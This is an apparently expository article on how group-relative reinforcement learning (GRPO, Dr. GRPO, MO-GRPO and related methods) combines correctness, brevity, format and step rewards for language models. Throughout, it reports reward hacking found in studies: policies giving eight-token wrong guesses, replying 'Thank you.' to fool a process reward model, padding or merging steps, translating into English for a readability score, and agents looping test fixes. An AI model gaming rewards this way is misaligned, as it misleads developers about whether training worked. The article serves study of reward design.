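# Combining several subtask rewards in group-relative reinforcement learning for language models, and how weighting schemes can be exploited

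## How group-relative training turns several rewards into one signal

Group-relative reinforcement learning methods train a language model by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt. A program or a second model scores the answers, and the training step then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Developers use these methods after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and mostly for tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, programming and calls to software tools. They often want answers to be not only correct but also short, or in a layout that other software can read. Each of these goals has its own reward, but the training step uses a single number per answer, so the developer has to choose how to combine the rewards.

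The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of proximal policy optimization that takes less compute. Proximal policy optimization needs an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer will score, whereas GRPO uses the group's average score. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with one reward for accuracy and one for format to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Combining accuracy and format rewards has been common since.

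### From scores to advantages

The policy is the model being trained. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy, or one complete episode when the model acts as an agent. The rollouts for one prompt form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and Guo and colleagues used 16. A verifier then marks each rollout. In mathematics, the verifier is usually a short program that compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. In programming, it runs a set of tests.

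Take a question that Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, use as their opening example: what remainder does 46⁹²⁵ leave on division by 21? The answer is 4. (46 leaves 4, 4³ = 64 leaves 1, and 925 is one more than a multiple of 3.) They score responses for correctness and for brevity, and brevity pays 1 for any response under 200 tokens and 0 for a longer one. Suppose the policy produces these four rollouts:

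| Rollout | Final answer | Tokens | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 205 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 260 | 0 | 0 |

Leave brevity aside for the moment. GRPO turns the correctness marks into advantages, one per rollout:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. The mean of 1, 0, 0, 0 is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so rollout 1 has an advantage of +1.73 and the three wrong ones have −0.58 each. (These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts. Some implementations divide by one fewer, which shrinks every advantage in the group by the same factor.)

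The update gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. It raises the probability of each token in rollout 1 and lowers the probability of each token in the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To keep the step small, a clip removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has left a set range, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference copy. Because the verifier scores only the final answer, an unnecessary step in a correct solution gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem.

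In reinforcement learning, "advantage" has long meant the value of an action minus the value of the average action in the same situation. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, point out that the quantities now called advantages rarely fit this definition and are simply weights that set how much each rollout contributes to the update. They tabulate more than two dozen such weightings. Treating advantages as weights is more useful for someone combining rewards, because any rule for combining them affects learning only through these weights.

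### Groups in which every reward is the same

If all four rollouts are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. Implementations then set the advantages to zero, so the policy learns nothing about the task from that prompt, even though generating the four responses took computer time.

Unanimous groups, in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a problem it solves 5% of the time, that is 66% of groups of eight. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and calculated that 44% of groups would be unanimous at the common size of eight. DAPO, another variant of GRPO,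 discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

With two rewards, however, the responses in a group can all score the same on one reward but differ on the other. If rollout 1 had also been wrong, correctness would not have affected the comparison, and the four responses would have differed only in that rollout 3 is short.

### Dropping the division: Dr. GRPO

Subtracting the mean is uncontroversial. It makes the updates less noisy and leaves their expected direction alone. The division by σ is another matter, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing it. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), uses

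Aᵢ = rᵢ − μ

so that the four rollouts above have advantages of +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Their complaint was that σ is small for questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and dividing by a small number gives those questions extra weight.

The size of this extra weight depends on whether one measures single rollouts or the whole group. In a group of eight with a single correct rollout, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, against +1 for a correct rollout in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, concludes that GRPO's signal is strongest on prompts where nearly all rollouts get the same result and very weak on prompts where the results are split. That is true of single rollouts but not of the group as a whole, since only one rollout in the lopsided group has the large advantage. Bay and Yearick prove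 that for right-or-wrong rewards, the total update from a group under GRPO equals σ times the difference between the average direction of its correct rollouts and that of its incorrect ones. Under Dr. GRPO the multiplier is σ². Evenly split groups therefore get the largest multiplier under both rules, but GRPO's division by σ narrows the gap. The one-in-eight group gets 66% of the even group's multiplier under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

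Dr. GRPO also changes how response length affects training, which matters for any run with a length reward. The original formula averages each rollout's update over its tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore discouraged a tenth as strongly as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, and a short correct answer gets a stronger push per token than a long one. So ordinary GRPO already favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, even without a length reward. In Dr. GRPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues divide by a constant instead of the response length. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, GRPO kept lengthening its responses after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test sets.

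Whether it also makes a model more accurate is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants using a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard version. Its average lead is smaller than the difference between its two runs. With such a small model and short training, the result is weak evidence either way.

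### Kinds of reward, and the weighted sum

Correctness and brevity in the example are both outcome rewards, because the verifier can compute them only once the response is finished. A process reward scores an intermediate step, such as the reduction of 46 to 4 in the first line of a solution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by whether the reward comes at the end of the response or at the end of each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO for process rewards, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps from that point on.

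Rewards also differ in purpose. *CONCUR* (2026), a study of training on many tasks and rewards at once, defines the primary reward as the one that measures success at the task itself. All other rewards are auxiliary. In the example, correctness is the primary reward and brevity is an auxiliary one. An auxiliary reward can take intermediate values. In *CONCUR*, a response receives the full length reward up to a reference length chosen for each prompt, and the reward then falls gradually to zero at twice that length.

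The simplest way to combine such components is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rₖ is the score of one component and wₖ is its weight. The total r then goes into the advantage formula as a single reward would. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general practice, usually with equal weights. Guo and colleagues combined accuracy and format rewards this way. When their later model mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, they added a third term, the share of words in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance to make the text readable.

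Applied to the four rollouts, the sum gives quite different advantages depending on the weights:

| Rollout | Correctness only | Equal weights | 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right, long) | +1.73 | +1.00 | +1.72 |
| 2 (wrong, long) | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.66 |
| 3 (wrong, short) | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.40 |
| 4 (wrong, long) | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.66 |

With equal weights, training encourages an eight-token wrong guess exactly as much as the only correct solution. Both have a total reward of 1, and the sum doesn't show which component it came from. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training discourages the guess, though less than the long wrong answers, but only because the group includes the correct solution, rollout 1. Without it, the guess would again be the only rollout with an above-average reward.

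Under GRPO only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling all of them doubles both the numerator and σ, whereas under Dr. GRPO doubling the weights doubles the update, much as a higher learning rate would. Under either method, a component that every rollout in a group earns adds the same amount to each total, so subtracting the mean removes it. Format rewards reach that state quickly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that in one of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, the format reward hit its maximum within about 60 steps. It also reports that nobody had rigorously tested whether the format reward helped. The format reward probably does little harm, since a correct solution can easily have the right layout too. A brevity reward is harder to combine with correctness, because the working that makes an answer correct also makes it longer.

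### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward used in training while the result it stands for gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal basis by asking how two rewards rank policies. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average amounts of the two rewards that a policy π earns. The rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ with

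J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Let J₁ be the trained reward and J₂ the true reward, meaning what the developer wants. A reversal occurs when moving from policy π to π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂, so the training log shows an improvement when the policy has become worse. In the paper's example, a household robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot earns reward only for the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the robot's reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1. If the robot earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible between any two fixed choices of rooms.

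The mathematics question also gives a hackable pair of rewards. Suppose one policy works the problem out, and 80% of its responses are correct and 20% are short. Another always guesses in eight tokens and is right 10% of the time. The equally weighted sum averages 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 for the solver and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for the guesser. If the developer wants correctness, the true values are 0.8 and 0.1, so the sum and the true reward rank the policies in opposite order. Weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on shortness put these two policies back in the right order, at 0.74 and 0.19.

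Those weights do not make the pair of rewards unhackable. A policy that is right 80% of the time and never short earns 0.72, while one that is right 79% of the time and always short earns about 0.81. The less accurate policy scores higher, which also counts as a reversal under the strict definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are nearly unavoidable. If every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Hackability in this sense is a property of the rewards, and it does not determine whether training will reach the bad policy or how much would be lost if it did.

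Later definitions are stricter. Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking as occurring when the policy that maximizes the combined reward earns less true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the trained policy with a base policy, a reference policy under which the trained reward and the true reward are correlated. Hacking has occurred if optimization leaves the true reward below what the base policy earned. Suppose a run with a brevity reward raises accuracy from 10% to 20%, but training on correctness alone would have raised it to 50%. That run may well count as hacking under Li and colleagues' definition, but it does not under the second definition if the base policy is the starting model, because accuracy rose.

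Both definitions also require the developer to specify the true reward. If a much shorter answer is worth a percentage point of accuracy, the policy that is right 79% of the time is the better one. No such trade would justify the policy that guesses. Li and colleagues obtained a similar policy when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the plain sum of correctness and brevity. Its response to the remainder question was eight tokens long and gave the answer as 1.

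## Scoring the intermediate steps

A reward for the final answer alone gives a near miss the same score as a response that goes wrong in its first line. A full solution to the remainder question has three steps before the answer: 46 leaves 4 on division by 21, 4³ leaves 1, and 925 is one more than a multiple of 3. If a rollout gets the first two right but the third wrong, its answer is wrong, and GRPO lowers the probability of every token in it, including the tokens of the two correct steps. A process reward can score the correct steps differently from the wrong one. The scores may come from a process reward model, a second model trained to judge steps, or from parts of the task that have checkable answers. Another source is sampling several continuations of a partial solution and counting how many succeed.

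### One advantage per step

The original GRPO paper gives each step its own advantage. A process reward model scores every step of every rollout, and GRPO pools all the scores in the group and normalizes them with the pool's mean and standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum from its own step onwards:

Aₜ = sum of r̃ⱼ over all steps j that end at or after token t

Here r̃ⱼ is the normalized score of step j. Suppose a group has only two rollouts, with step scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0. The pool's mean is 0.83 and its standard deviation is 0.37, so a correct step normalizes to +0.45 and the wrong one to −2.24. The advantages are:

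| Step scores | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | +1.34 | +0.89 | +0.45 |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1.34 | −1.79 | −2.24 |

The wrong step gets the largest negative advantage, but training also discourages the two correct steps before it, because their sums include the wrong step. If both rollouts word the second step identically, its two advantages add up to −0.89, so the policy becomes less likely to write that correct step.

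The sum also makes the number of steps matter. If a third rollout spreads the same correct working over six steps, its first step gets +1.81, compared with +0.90 for the first step of the three-step version. A policy can therefore gain by splitting the same work into more steps. In the original paper's comparison, however, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better on two mathematics benchmarks with step scores than with outcome scores.

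### Sums and minimums

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that summing step rewards is the main reason process rewards get hacked. They trained a process reward model on human judgements of solution steps and used its scores to train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. Their main runs used RLOO, a group-relative method that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

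In one example, a response has three planning steps and six solving steps. The reward model gave the planning steps high scores and four of the solving steps negative scores. With summed scores, the planning steps get advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solving steps get negative advantages, including the two that scored well. Training on summed scores taught the policy to plan without solving anything. These runs collapsed at training step 25, even when they also included verified answers. By step 80, their average benchmark score was about 30, down from 39.5 before training.

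Their alternative values a response by its worst step. If step w has the lowest score, the return of step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

In practice they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T) and sum as before. With a small T, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. In the nine-step example, every step now gets a negative advantage, with the largest reduction at the fifth step, the first with a negative score. Padding no longer helps, because extra steps cannot raise a minimum. Runs with this rule stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and reached an average score of 49.3 without any verified answers, compared with 48.3 for training on verified answers alone.

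The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, as happened in every experiment that used only the process reward model. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to output nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right, so a step's score cannot depend on whether anything follows it. A polite sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high.

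Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems stopped this and raised the average to 53.3, five points higher than with verified answers alone. Most of that lead comes from one small competition set, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods differ by about three points or less, and neither is consistently ahead. With two other base models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so it probably helps, but by less than five points.

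Subtracting an average can make the number of steps matter again. Cheng and colleagues also tried subtracting the other rollouts' average step score from the score of each step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total of 0.5. After the subtraction, the response with two steps scores 0.3 and the one with ten steps scores −0.5. Under this rule, the policy learned to write its whole answer as one very long step.

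### Paying only for consecutive steps

When the marks are only 1 or 0, the minimum is 0 unless every step is right, so a rollout that solved most of the task earns no more than one that solved none of it. A sum does give partial credit, but it also pays for guesses. Suppose the prompt splits the remainder question into four parts:

1. What does 46 leave on division by 21?
2. What is the smallest power of 4 that leaves 1?
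3. What does 925 leave on division by 3?
4. What does 46⁹²⁵ leave on division by 21?

The first two parts narrow the final answer to 4, 16 or 1, so a rollout that gets part 3 wrong still has a one-in-three chance of guessing part 4 correctly. If each part is rewarded independently, a correct guess gets the same reward as a derivation, which weakens the incentive to learn part 3.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, reward only the parts a rollout solves before its first failure, so marks of (1,1,0,1) become (1,1,0,0). They then normalize each part's rewards separately across the group and apply the resulting advantage only to the tokens of that part's answer. An early answer is therefore not penalized for a later failure.

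In a group of four rollouts with marks of (1,1,1,1), (1,1,0,1), (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0), the second rollout's guess at part 4 gets an advantage of +1.00 without the correction, the same as the first rollout's derived answer. With the correction, the guess gets −0.58 and the derived answer gets +1.73.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, write the same idea as a product. Let Πᵢ be the product of the marks for the first i subquestions, which is 1 only if all of them are right, and let a be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. With m subquestions before the final one, the reward is

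R = β(Π₁ + … + Πₘ)/m + (1 − β)Πₘa

They set β to 0.5. The sum of the products equals the number of subquestions solved before the first failure, so each of those subquestions adds β/m to the reward. The final answer adds to the reward only if every subquestion is right. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they use the total as a single reward for the whole rollout in ordinary GRPO, so all tokens in the rollout share one advantage.

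The rules pay quite different amounts for the same marks:

| Marks for the four parts | Independent sum | Unbroken run | SCOPE-RL product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The last row shows the drawback of the stricter rules. A rollout gets no reward if it misreads the first part but solves everything else, or if it validly bypasses the first part. Jiang and colleagues warn that an ambiguous subproblem can block the credit for all later progress. To limit this, they give only half of each group the divided version of the problem, while the other half gets the original question and an ordinary outcome reward.

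Their ablation on Qwen3-4B-Base is the clearest test of the correction. Over five benchmarks, the full method averaged 44.2 and the version without the correction averaged 41.9. A third version, which included the same subproblems in the prompt but checked only the final answer, averaged 43.9. Independent step credit was therefore worse than no step credit, and corrected step credit was only 0.3 points better than none. Ordinary GRPO on the undivided problems averaged 40.3, so most of the improvement came from putting the subproblems in the prompt.

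Liu, Xu and colleagues report a larger effect. They use subquestions only where fewer than half of a group's rollouts succeed. This raised Qwen3-8B's average from 55.8% under ordinary GRPO to 65.9%. The average was 58.5% with subquestions for every problem and 56.9% with none. In another ablation, the requirement that earlier answers be right contributed more than any other part of the reward. A second stage, which rewards well-organized reasoning in correct solutions only, added half a point. The comparison held the number of optimizer updates equal, but their method samples a new group of responses whenever it switches to subquestions, so it generates more text per update.

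### Rewards that cannot be collected in circles

An agent that works over many turns can collect some step rewards more than once. For example, a programming agent that earns 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass can repeatedly break and repair the test, earning another 0.1 each time. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the reward and gave a form that avoids them.

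The developer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for example the number of tests that pass. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the rewards over an episode are

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

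Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. With γ = 1, breaking the test subtracts exactly as much reward as repairing it adds, and any loop back to the same state adds zero. With γ below 1, a loop of n steps adds γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is never positive if Φ(s) ≥ 0.

If all episodes also end at the same potential, the shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping rewards of this form preserve the optimal policy in general, and that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other form does so without further assumptions about the task.

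Group normalization preserves this guarantee in one case and weakens it in others. All rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so they start at the same potential. If they also end at the same potential, shaping adds the same amount to each rollout's total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The guarantee then holds, but shaping has no effect unless it changes the credit given to individual steps.

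Normalizing individual steps can make loops rewarding again. When GRPO pools the step rewards, subtracts the pool's mean μ from each and divides by the standard deviation σ, a loop of n steps adds −nμ/σ instead of zero. This is positive whenever μ is negative, which happens in the programming example if the agents in the group break more tests than they repair.

Dividing by σ causes a separate problem, because it cancels the coefficient meant to keep the shaping small. Take four failed rollouts whose shaping totals are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A coefficient of 0.1 reduces these to 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. Normalizing either set gives advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as a correctness reward would give one correct rollout and three wrong ones.

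*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that rewarding intermediate steps can end in complete failure at the task. Wang trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. After each turn, the policy received a small reward for any improvement in how well it had predicted its next observation. This reward was 0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), so it could add at most 0.1 over an episode, while success earned 10. All three sizes settled into situations where nothing surprising happened, and ended with perfect predictions, episodes that ran to the 50-turn limit and no successes.

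The four-billion-parameter model ended at success rates of 1% or less whether the coefficient was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. When Wang removed only the division by σ, success rose to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. Discarding the groups in which every rollout failed gave 39.6%, and fading the reward out early in training gave 40.1%. Even without the division, the reward brought no benefit, since training with neither the reward nor the division reached 52.6%.

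The collapse is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which requires a potential that depends only on the state, whereas Wang's potential scores the policy's own predictions. Wang's implementation also treated each turn as a separate sample with its own reward, so the bounded episode total never entered the advantage. However, the coefficient cancels arithmetically whenever a small reward is the only difference within a group. Whether this causes harm depends on what the policy can do to raise the reward. When Wang substituted random potentials that the policy could not influence, success fell to 23.4% rather than to zero.

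Even a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can slow learning. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, tested this on a chain of 60 states with a simple tabular learner. The learner was slower with nineteen equally rewarded subgoals than with a reward at the goal and a penalty for each step. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards grew towards the goal than when they were equal. A language model is very different from a 60-state chain, but the result is a reason to measure whether step rewards help.

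### Whether step rewards pay for themselves

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, with 1,668 training runs on six small models, though some of the runs concern the choice of training problems. To compute their main step reward, they cut each response at five fixed points and sample four continuations from each point. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the value of the text so far, and each segment's credit is the change in this estimate from its start to its end. If the estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.25 across a segment, that segment gets −0.5, which the method adds to the ordinary GRPO advantage of its tokens.

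These continuations are expensive. They made up 91% of all generated tokens, so with the same number of tokens ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the step reward 50. The ranking of the two methods depends on what the comparison holds equal. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, the step reward's accuracy differed from that of ordinary GRPO as follows:

| Held equal | Difference in percentage points |
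|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 |
| Training time | −7.8 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |

The deficit is smaller at equal training time than at equal tokens, because the continuations are only generated and scored, which takes less time per token than training on them. The deficit at equal tokens recurred on three Qwen3 models, where it was 8 to 10 points.

Versions that needed less computation lost less. With one continuation per cut instead of four, the deficit was 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. Singh and colleagues also replaced the continuations with a small learned predictor of success. At equal tokens, one form of the predictor scored slightly below ordinary GRPO and the other slightly above, both within a point, but fitting the predictor took time, and both trailed at equal training time. In a further study, they gave four versions of the continuation-based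 reward as much training time as ordinary GRPO needed to use up its token budget, and none outperformed it. That study used a strict verifier because the models had drifted away from the required answer format under a lenient one. Extra computation helped more when they used it to choose problems that the policy solves about half the time, which gained 0.8 and 1.7 points at equal tokens on two of the six models.

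A separate experiment varied the weight of the step reward while holding the number of updates equal. Accuracy stayed within three points of ordinary GRPO with weights between 0.25 and 1, but was 12.4 points lower with a weight of 5. Yet the step reward still pointed in the right direction. Singh and colleagues compared its update with a separate estimate of the direction that would most increase accuracy, looking only at the part of the update that distinguishes tokens within a response. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%.

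A gradient check can't justify a high weight, because a gradient describes only the next small change to the current policy, and a series of large changes can do harm even if each starts in a good direction. In the high-weight runs, the policy's token choices became much more random, and its divergence from the starting model, by the usual measure, was about 30 times that in the low-weight runs. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of over-optimization.

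The study is weaker evidence about step rewards that need no continuations. Its models were small, its responses had at most 768 tokens, and it cut them at fixed positions instead of at the ends of reasoning steps. Jiang and colleagues' subproblems need a larger model only once, before training, and a program can then check the answers with little compute. Cheng and colleagues report that training with their process rewards reached the same accuracy as training with verified answers in about 30% as many updates. But Singh and colleagues' results show how misleading a comparison by number of updates can be. Counting updates leaves out the work of labelling steps, training the reward model and running it on every response.

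### The step credit already in GRPO

Ordinary GRPO also has an advantage that such comparisons can hide. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO gives credit to steps even with outcome rewards alone, whenever several rollouts begin with the same words.

In the group of four rollouts from the start, rollout 1 had an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Suppose rollouts 1, 2 and 4 all open with the same sentence, which reduces 46 to 4. The tokens of that sentence occur three times in the update, with advantages that add up to +0.58, or +0.19 on average. Treating the sentence as a step gives the same number. One of its three continuations is right, so its step reward is 1/3. Subtracting the group's mean of 0.25 and dividing by its standard deviation of 0.43 gives +0.19. GRPO therefore mildly encourages the shared opening and discourages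 the point where rollouts 2 and 4 depart from rollout 1. Singh and colleagues used extra continuations to get the same kind of estimate, but here the group's own rollouts serve as the continuations.

The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight in the update, as in DAPO and common software packages, and that each batch of rollouts is used for only one update. Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings arise often in real training. They also found that widely shared steps dominate the update, because a step counts once for every rollout that contains it. If the rollouts that share an opening have a lower average reward than the whole group, training discourages that opening even in a rollout that succeeds. Their variant, λ-GRPO, adds a factor that corrects for how often each step occurs. It beat standard GRPO on reasoning benchmarks and reached its peak about twice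 as fast, with almost no extra computation.

The equivalence describes what GRPO already does and does not make its credit assignment more accurate. The implicit estimate for a step is shared only between rollouts that are identical word for word up to that point, so two rollouts that phrase the same step differently share no estimate for it. A correct step that occurs only in a failed rollout still gets a negative advantage, and correcting this requires scoring the step explicitly.

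## Adding the rewards before or after normalizing them

A run with several reward components can add and normalize them in either order. Ordinary GRPO adds the weighted components first and then normalizes the total, whose standard deviation in the group is σ. The alternative is to normalize each component with its own mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ and then add:

A = w₁(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − μₙ)/σₙ

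The two orders differ only in how they divide the rewards. Subtracting the means gives the same result either way, because the mean of a weighted total is the weighted total of the means. Adding the rewards first divides every component by the same number, while normalizing them first divides each component by its own standard deviation. Normalizing first therefore has the same effect as changing each component's weight from wₖ to wₖ/σₖ for that prompt.

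For the four answers to the remainder question, the order makes almost no difference. One rollout is correct and another is short, so correctness and brevity have the same standard deviation, 0.43. With equal weights, normalizing first gives the rollouts advantages of +1.15, −1.15, +1.15 and −1.15, compared with +1, −1, +1 and −1 when the rewards are added first. The eight-token guess is still reinforced as much as the correct solution. The order changes the rollouts' relative advantages only when the components differ in spread.

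### How spread becomes influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a component's influence by the correlation between its score and the advantage. Suppose K components have equal weights, and the group is so large that its mean and standard deviation match the true ones. The covariance of component i with the advantage is its covariance with the total, divided by σ:

Cov(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / σ

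Here σᵢ² is the component's variance and Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other components. To turn a covariance into a correlation, one divides by both standard deviations. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so only σᵢ remains:

Corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

If the components are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ, the component's standard deviation divided by the total's. For example, two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 give a total with a standard deviation of √(1 + 25) = 5.10, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second component then almost entirely determines the advantage, even though both weights are 1. If each component is first normalized separately, both have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, and both correlations are 0.71. With K uncorrelated components normalized this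 way, each correlation is 1/√K.

A yes-or-no reward that the policy earns with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If the policy solves 5% of its attempts at a hard problem and half of its responses are short, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.22 and brevity has one of 0.50. With equal weights and no correlation, their influences are 0.40 and 0.92, so correctness, the harder task, starts with less than half the influence of brevity.

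The effect is weaker in small groups. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a yes-or-no reward in a group of four has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it varies, so separate normalization mainly affects rewards with intermediate values. In a group of 16, the standard deviation ranges from 0.25 to 0.52.

Adding rewards before normalizing them is riskier when they are negatively correlated. If the components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a correlation of −0.5, the formula gives the first an influence of −0.33 and the second an influence of 0.98. Rollouts that do well on the first component then tend to get negative advantages, so training works against that component. Normalizing separately gives both components an influence of 0.5. Dr. GRPO does not help, because removing a shared divisor does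 not change any of the correlations.

### Translation into the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues use the name MO-GRPO for normalizing each reward separately and then adding them with equal weights. They first tried it on a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly picks one of 50 options and receives three rewards, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The same option is best for all three rewards, so the experiment shows how a noisy reward can interfere with learning more precise ones, but not how the methods handle conflicting goals.

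The translation experiment used three models of about three billion parameters each, trained to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy with BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other measured readability with jReadability, a formula for Japanese text. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model.

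| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
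| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

Under GRPO, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it answered with a simplified English version of the source sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. The spreads fit the theory. On news texts, Llama's accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 0.064 and its readability scores one of 0.205, which would give influences of 0.30 and 0.95 if the two were uncorrelated. (These figures describe the spread across different texts, but readability also had the larger standard deviation during training.)

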